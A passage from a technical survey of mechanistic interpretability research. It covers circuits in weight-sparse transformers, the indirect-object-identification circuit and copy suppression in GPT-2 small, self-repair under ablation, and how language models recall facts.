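| Last token | 10 (attention) | The head's value to channel 83 | 1 |

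Channel 985 is positive for both single and double quotation marks. Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the last token, the query of the layer-10 head is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark, where channel 985 is high. It then copies the value of channel 460 from the opening mark to the last token, and the sign of that value determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

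Channel 460 could not serve as both key and value. With a constant query, its negative activation at a single quotation mark would reduce attention to the token the head must attend to.

The circuit has 12 nodes, because channels 985 and 460 each count once where the MLP writes them and once where the head reads them. With every other node fixed at its average value, these nodes perform the task almost perfectly. Removing them from the full model severely damages its performance.

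Gao and colleagues also tested whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised it by 0.000147. So the constant accounts for most of what the query contributes, though some variation matters on other text.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges, nine of them in the circuit, so they also do things outside this task. Some nodes nevertheless keep the same meaning on ordinary code. The head's output to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this node as an especially clear example, and others are less consistent.

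In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights from the same model one at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where the predictions changed, and scored how well the rule accounted for the effect. A score of 1 means that the weight matters only where the rule applies. The weights from channels 207 and 205 to the two neurons scored 0.99 and 0.98. Other inputs to the same neurons scored as low as 0.34 and 0.00, so some of these neurons' connections have no simple description.

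Across the model's MLPs, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule for when the weight matters that held reliably on new text. The figure was 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary "dense" model, where nearly all weights are nonzero. These rules don't describe what the weights compute.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In a second task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The circuit for this task, from a different sparse model, measures how deeply the list is nested and then compares the result with a threshold.

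The measurement takes place in layer 2. One head has a value channel that is high at every opening bracket. Its query is almost zero, so all tokens get about the same attention score and the head simply averages the values over the text so far. At position i it writes

depth signal ≈ c × (number of opening brackets up to i) / i

where c is a constant. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.05c, and a nested list with two gives 0.1c.

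A head in layer 4 turns this graded signal into a yes or no. The depth signal enters its query, so a deeper list produces higher attention scores. The head also has an attention sink, a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax that absorbs attention when the scores are low. With scores z(j) and a sink of s, the share of attention left for actual tokens is

Σ e^z(j) / (e^s + Σ e^z(j))

This share is 2% if the sum over tokens is e⁴ (about 55) times smaller than e^s, and 98% if the sum is e⁴ times larger. The head writes almost nothing in a flat list, where most of the attention goes to the sink, but in a nested list it writes a strong signal that raises the logit of `]]`.

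The simplified diagram of this circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but it omits more than the quotation-mark diagram does. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also removed 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to compensate. Layer 3 seems mainly to amplify the depth signal. Removing its contribution raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007.

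### An error predicted from the circuit

The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of opening brackets. If the nested list in the example grows from 20 to 40 tokens without any new opening brackets, its depth signal falls from 0.1c to 0.05c, the same as the short flat list's. The model is therefore likely to close long nested lists with a single `]` by mistake. An extra opening bracket earlier in the text should cause the opposite error by raising the average.

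Both errors occurred. When a comment above a flat list contained an unmatched `[`, the model closed the list with `]]`. For the other error, Gao and colleagues gave the full, unpruned model nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the depth signal weakened and the probability of `]]` fell with it, until the model chose the wrong ending.

The circuit predicted how the whole model would fail on inputs that weren't used to find it, which is stronger evidence than good performance on the original task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but the same error can have different causes, and the researchers didn't trace the circuit in those models.

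### Remembering the type of a variable

The third circuit the researchers examined by hand resembles induction. The code defines a variable with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and the model must later follow `current` with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the token `set()` or `""`. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 matches the name against this copy and retrieves the type, which is another example of K-composition. The two heads use seven query-key and value channels with 100 edges in total. The researchers say this explanation is only partial.

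### How much smaller the circuits are

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on general Python code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits further but makes it less capable. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, probably because there are more possible connections to select from. The researchers couldn't keep circuits this readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes this as a challenge.

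A replication by Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, supports the size advantage but raises doubts about the pruning. Sparse models trained on simple English stories had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and the result was mixed on a third.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task for which the model should have no circuit. The task was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Evidently, selectively removing parts of the model can create a new mechanism from the parts that remain.

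Pruning can also misrepresent a mechanism that does exist. In one model, a head attended strongly to the name in the sentence, but in the pruned circuit the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels responded almost only to names.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The pruning prompts always had one male and one female name. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. A circuit that always picks the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name would produce this result.

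Normalisation is part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales it back up, which exaggerates the effect of the few remaining nodes. Holding the scaling factors at their original values produced much larger circuits, though these were not always more faithful.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to a fixed average, which may give more faithful circuits. This criticism also applies less to the bracket circuit, since the long-list test used the full model. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which removed nodes take values from random training examples.

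### Cost, and links to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The fast units are inefficient at handling scattered nonzero weights, so the researchers don't expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

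The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP step. Training also required that switching from one model to the other partway through the computation preserve the dense model's predictions.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's "which kind" channel to its value for a single quote and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. A similar edit had a weaker effect. It was intended to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True` and add a colon. The bridges can locate some of the information the dense model uses, but these edits don't establish that its circuit has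 the same steps as the sparse model's.

Making a model sparse after training can also change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that circuits in a version of GPT-2 with sparser attention overlapped only about 40–50% with those in the original.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original weights by approximating each weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each number passed between A and B depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit.

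Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way, then adjusted the nonzero values with further training. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, and needed less than 1% as much training text. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar quality and size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, while their method still found circuits that mattered. Because the further training changes the model, the circuits belong to a modified copy of GPT-2. They also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix.

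Sparse activations are an alternative to sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. For 14 of 15 test prompts, at most 50 neurons were needed to retain 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, while the quotation-mark circuit covers every prompt in its task.

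## Choosing the right name in a sentence

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together carry out roughly this rule. The circuit contains an induction circuit but uses its output for a different purpose.

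The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. Since e^3.56 is about 35, the model typically makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. Its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

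### The route through the sentence

In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Records where the earlier "John" is |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
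| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Also records where the earlier "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | The names | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Mostly the names | Matters mainly when the name movers are missing |

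The model detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads use K-composition: previous-token heads write a trace of "John" at "went", and the induction heads at the second "John" match that trace. An induction head would normally then promote "went", the word after the first "John", but here later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads produce this pointer.

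The S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there, which is V-composition. Their output then enters the queries of the name movers, which is Q-composition, and makes them attend less to the first "John". The name movers then put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and their OV halves copy that name to the output.

The longest chain therefore has four heads, each in a higher layer than the last: a previous-token head, an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. The three links between them use K-, V- and Q-composition in that order.

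### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, starting at the logits. They took the replacement outputs from similar sentences with three unrelated names.

The researchers first patched the direct path from each head to the logits at the final "to". Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. To check that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names, they took the vector at a name after the first MLP and passed it through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

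The name movers' queries were the most likely reason they attend to "Mary", since their values seemed only to carry the name and the key at "Mary" comes too early in the sentence to reflect the repetition of "John". Patching the routes into the queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four at once moved attention back towards the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads depended mostly on their values, which the researchers traced to duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. They traced the S-inhibition heads' keys to three heads with less focused attention, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. They traced the induction heads' keys at "went" to the two previous-token heads. They found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries, so this circuit doesn't seem to use the Q-composition version of induction that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2.

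Most of the early heads behave the same way on repeated random tokens, which have no grammar. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest scores for attending to the previous token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five induction heads. Head 0.10 failed the equivalent test for duplicate tokens. In ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name.

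The circuit leaves all the MLPs in place, which is a gap in the explanation. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them except the first changed the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John".

### A place in the text and a name

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from the name "John" or from the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal, and using different names or exchanging their roles changes the token signal. The logit differences were:

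| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects nearly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, while t is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reversed one. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal, so it determines which name gets the higher logit when the two conflict. That name is "John" if only the position signal is reversed, and "Mary" if only the token signal is reversed.

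The position signal seems to be relative. Lengthening the start of the sentence moved both copies of "John" later without changing the distance between them, and the logit difference stayed almost the same, at 3.57.

The duplicate-token and induction heads supply most of the position signal. Altering the position information in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of the effect. The token signal must therefore come from elsewhere, probably directly from the vector at the second "John", which already contains the name.

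### How well the circuit matches the model

When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLPs, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, a faithfulness of 87%. The odds in favor of the right name fell from 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

A simpler circuit with 13 heads did even better on this measure. It left out the negative and backup name movers and the three less focused heads, and its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's.

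The completeness test distinguishes the two circuits. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class, had similar effects on the 26-head circuit and the full model. The same removals often damaged the 13-head circuit far more than the model, where other heads could compensate. But the larger circuit also failed when the researchers searched for the sets that would best expose differences from the model. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and nobody has clearly explained what they reveal.

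To test minimality, the researchers found, for every head, a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Some heads barely met this threshold. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 changed the logit difference by 0.04 once all the other name movers and the negative heads were removed.

Removing whole classes of heads from the isolated circuit shows more clearly which ones matter. The logit difference was 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous-token heads. Neither way of detecting the repetition is enough by itself, at least in the isolated circuit.

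### Heads that push against the answer

Removing both negative name movers from the circuit raised the logit difference to 4.07. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong answer produces a high loss in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation in *Copy Suppression* by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text.

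Suppose earlier layers complete "All's fair in love and" with "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" more likely. The head does this whenever earlier components strongly predict a word that is already in the text. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and suppress it, but not strongly enough to change the answer.

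The weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. In a simplified test of the QK half, a prediction of a token matched that token better than any other for 96% of the vocabulary.

To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted to come next, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then calculated

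share explained = 1 − D(suppression kept) / D(head removed)

where D measures how far the model's predictions move from the original. The result was 76.9%. This covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its influence on the loss.

Why models develop such heads is unclear. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the hedging idea. But better calibration could also be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

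### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the resulting model showed that other heads now supplied the answer. The researchers chose eight of these heads, using a cutoff of 2% of the logit difference, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

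This compensation is called self-repair, and copy suppression explains part of it. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution rose after the name movers were removed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase.

The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, and attend to it more when the name movers are removed. The researchers expected the backup heads to react to the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Removing only that part made little difference to most backup heads, so these must respond to something else in the output.

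Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout may contribute, but self-repair doesn't require it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer led another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout.

"Backup" may also be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that these heads sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed from the model. They also gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to move names. Both groups may respond to the same signal that a name is needed, which the name movers cancel once they have supplied one. If so, the backup heads are later heads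 with a similar job.

### What an ablation result means

Judged only by the 5% drop, the name movers would seem almost irrelevant, yet they write most of the answer directly to the output. Rushing and Nanda express the discrepancy as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this for individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, and found self-repair in many later heads. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, so the right token's logit rose when the head was removed.

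Some of this repair happens even when no other head or MLP changes its output. The final normalisation often scales up what is left after a head is removed, as it did in Drori's pruned sparse models. By a rough measure, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. Setting outputs to zero can distort the scale especially strongly.

MLP neurons can also cause self-repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of an MLP layer's self-repair, but these neurons varied with the prompt.

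A small ablation effect can therefore mean that a head is unimportant or that other parts have compensated for its loss. Ablation also puts the model in an unusual state, which may never occur on real text. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches still work despite the compensation, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even after partial repair. But borderline heads are easier to misclassify, and on a narrow task the repair may be almost complete, as it was for the name movers. Researchers can reduce the risk of being misled by also measuring direct effects, patching single paths and holding the normalisation fixed.

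### Changing the sentence

If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, or odds of about 3.4 to 1, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases. Inserting the same kind of sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

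*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit does much better than the full model on such variants. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to "John", because the heads that detect repetition are active mainly at that name.

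The researchers had built the position of the wrong answer into the circuit, whereas the full model has to compute it. Tests on the original sentences couldn't reveal this difference, because only one name was ever repeated. The circuit correctly predicted a way to make the model fail, but its failure rate when run in isolation is a poor estimate of how often the model will fail.

### The same heads in another task

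A circuit for one kind of sentence is of more interest if other tasks use it too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a similar name circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, and compares it with the circuit for a question about colours. Each colour prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

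Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to guide heads that copy an answer from the text. The repeated word is the name to avoid in the name task and the object in question in the colour task. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads bring information about that object to the last token, replacing three inhibition heads and a negative name mover used in the name task.

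GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit work more like the name circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap alone, which depends on the 2% cutoff.

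Both tasks require choosing one of several words in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Larger models and longer training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the name circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, following each model through 300 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared in all of the models after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task.

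Individual heads then changed function. In the smallest of these models, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. When heads stopped performing a function, other heads took it over, and performance stayed stable.

The overall method changed much less. At each stage of the circuit, the researchers calculated how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected types. Name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the output, and the shares for earlier stages were generally above 50%. These shares stayed fairly steady through training. Some details differed between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the larger ones, had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

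The role of the negative heads also varies between models, since the same behavior can help the answer in one model and hurt it in another. In the Pythia models, copy suppression helps because earlier layers already predict both names and these heads mainly suppress the repeated one. Something similar happens in GPT-2 medium, where the negative head attends only to the second "John" and is the most important head for the logit difference.

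Two studies from 2026 recovered much of the circuit in GPT-2 small with new methods. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the model's gradients that stayed the same when they reworded a prompt. They used no corrupted prompts, and the ten heads they ranked highest all belonged to the known circuit. Across 12 tasks, many early attention heads were widely shared, while later layers contained circuits specific to small families of tasks. The name and colour tasks could belong to one such family.

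*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) instead compared each head's output with the direction that separates the two answers. It found compact circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small and in models from the Qwen, Llama and OPT families. This shows that a small part of each model can do the task, but not that the models all use the same classes of heads.

Saurez and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues that name movers depend mostly on their queries, but they found that S-inhibition heads depend mostly on keys rather than values. However, Saurez and colleagues examined only the last token and how far each head's output pointed towards the answer. S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues measured that effect directly with path patching, so their result is better evidence about the role of S-inhibition heads in this circuit.

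## Recalling a single fact about a named thing

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model has to retrieve "Paris" from its weights, whereas in the name task the right answer is already in the sentence and the model only has to pick it. The model retrieves "Paris" partly at the word "Tower" and partly at the final "of".

### From "Tower" to "Paris"

Early layers join the subject's tokens. "Eiffel" and "Tower" are separate tokens, and neither is enough to identify the building. Attention heads at "Tower" can copy information from "Eiffel", and the MLPs can then respond to the combination.

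This step needs a nonlinear component. Suppose a model gave each part of a name a basketball score and added the scores. If "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" both scored high, then "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" would score at least as high as one of them, because the two pairs of names have the same total score. A neuron that computes max(0, m + j − 1) avoids this. If m is 1 for "Michael" and j is 1 for "Jordan", and each is 0 otherwise, the neuron is active only when both words are present.

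Next, the MLPs at "Tower" add what the model associates with the building, such as Paris, France and iron. They can't select the city because the vector at "Tower" doesn't depend on the words after it. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is in the city of") moves to the last token, "of". Attention heads in later layers then attend from "of" to "Tower" and extract the attribute that matches the relation.

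### Causal tracing

Much of this account goes back to two studies of models that are now old and small. In the first, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, a denoising form of activation patching. As *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it, researchers corrupt the prompt by adding noise to the subject's tokens, then restore the clean vector at one token position i and one layer ℓ. The effect of that vector on the probability P of the right answer is

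effect(i, ℓ) = P(answer, subject corrupted, vector restored) − P(answer, subject corrupted)

If restoring this one vector has a large effect, the vector contained enough information about the subject to recover the answer. In a variant, researchers hold the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while they restore the vector. If restoring it then has less effect, some of the vector's influence went through the MLPs.

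The tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues checked this with ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in an MLP's weights. They applied it at different layers and tokens, then tested whether the model gave the new answer to reworded prompts and kept its old answers about other subjects. The model did best on both tests after edits at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and its performance on reworded prompts peaked with edits around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, always instilled the new answer, but the model then got nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects wrong.

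Successfully editing a fact does not prove that the edited weights normally supply it. Hase and other researchers showed in 2023 that edits can also change a fact in layers where causal tracing does not locate it.

### Blocking attention between positions

This discrepancy partly motivated *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues asked when information moves to the last token. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

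Only attention can move information between positions, so the researchers blocked selected attention connections by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. They blocked each connection across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer could pass through a neighbouring one.

Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had the most effect in lower layers, where it cut the probability by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject. The order was the same in prompts that put the relation before the subject, so it doesn't just follow word order.

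To see what the subject's vector contains at that point, the researchers multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final output, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, those for "Joe Montana" included "NFL" and "quarterback". The researchers then counted how many of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL's initial token vectors, the share averaged about 19%, even using the token with the highest share from each subject.

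The early MLPs supply most of these attributes. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The unembedding gives only a rough reading of a vector partway through the model, especially in early layers. But the share kept rising in the last few layers, where the reading is more accurate, so this error probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

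### How attention extracts the answer

Geva and colleagues next examined what the attention heads in each layer add to the last token. They counted an extraction whenever the token that a layer's attention output promoted most was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The rate for attention depended on what the last token could attend to:

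| The last token can attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 68.2% |
| The subject's last token and itself | 44.4% |
| All subject tokens and itself | 42.1% |
| Subject tokens only | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |

Two positions are enough for about two thirds of the extractions, so much of the relevant information has gathered there. The last token needs access to its own vector because that vector contains the relation.

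The heads can extract an attribute that isn't the most prominent one in the subject's vector. When an extraction occurred, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th of some 50,000 tokens in the subject's vector, but first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

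Some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention heads themselves. The OV matrix of a head implies a score for every pair of subject token s and answer a:

score(s, a) = emb(s) W_OV u(a)

where u(a) is the unembedding vector of the answer. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its ten highest scores for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL these mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds of them. The true share could be higher or lower, because heads in a running model read the enriched vector and not the initial token vector that the formula uses.

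The roles of MLPs and attention also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but reports that attention plays a larger part than MLPs in models based on Qwen. The overall route may still be similar, but "MLPs store facts and attention moves them" is too simple as a general rule.

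### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several different mechanisms contribute to the logits. Each is too weak or too unspecific to give the answer alone, but the right answer gets the highest logit because all of them contribute to it. This process is less orderly than the account so far, which resembles a database query in which the relation selects one attribute of the subject.

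The table shows how this could work for the Eiffel Tower. The logits are made up for illustration, and the last column gives the probability of "Paris" if these four words were the only candidates.

| Contribution | Paris | France | Rome | iron | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 41% |
| Heads that read the relation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 48% |
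| MLPs at the last token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37% |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 93% |

The first row promotes everything connected with the tower, and the second promotes cities in general. Only their sum can separate "Paris" from its closest competitor, even though no component looks up "the city of the Eiffel Tower".

Addition works here because the softmax turns sums of logits into products of odds. The subject heads make "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome", and the relation heads make it about 20 times as likely as "France". Adding the two contributions makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as either alternative. The sum is also robust, since "Paris" would still have a probability of 89% without the MLP row.

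The choice of measure can also hide part of a circuit. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 in the first row and 0 in the other two, so a researcher who used only that measure would conclude that the relation heads and the MLPs do nothing. Chughtai and colleagues say that looking beyond a single narrow circuit let them find mechanisms that earlier work had missed. Their dataset was small, so the balance between the mechanisms could differ for other kinds of facts.

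The additive account and the extraction account are compatible. The relation can determine which attribute one head extracts while other heads separately promote all cities. Those other heads might also explain why GPT-2 XL's attention layers still promoted the right answer for 30.2% of prompts when the last token couldn't attend to the subject, since the relation alone may make the answer likely for some prompts. Some subject information could also have reached the last token through other words.

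### Several routes to the same fact

A fact that depends on many contributions should be hard to trace to a single place in the model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used repeated patching in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to look for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject's vector before the model can produce a given attribute. The sets often skipped layers, and several sets could work equally well for the same fact.

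Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is misleading. But their patches show only which routes can produce the answer. The model may not use the routes through deeper layers on ordinary text, and the researchers suggest that these routes could be useless leftovers from training.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, traced fact recall to single MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w, scaled by its activation a, to the residual stream, so its contribution always lies along the same line. To translate w into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

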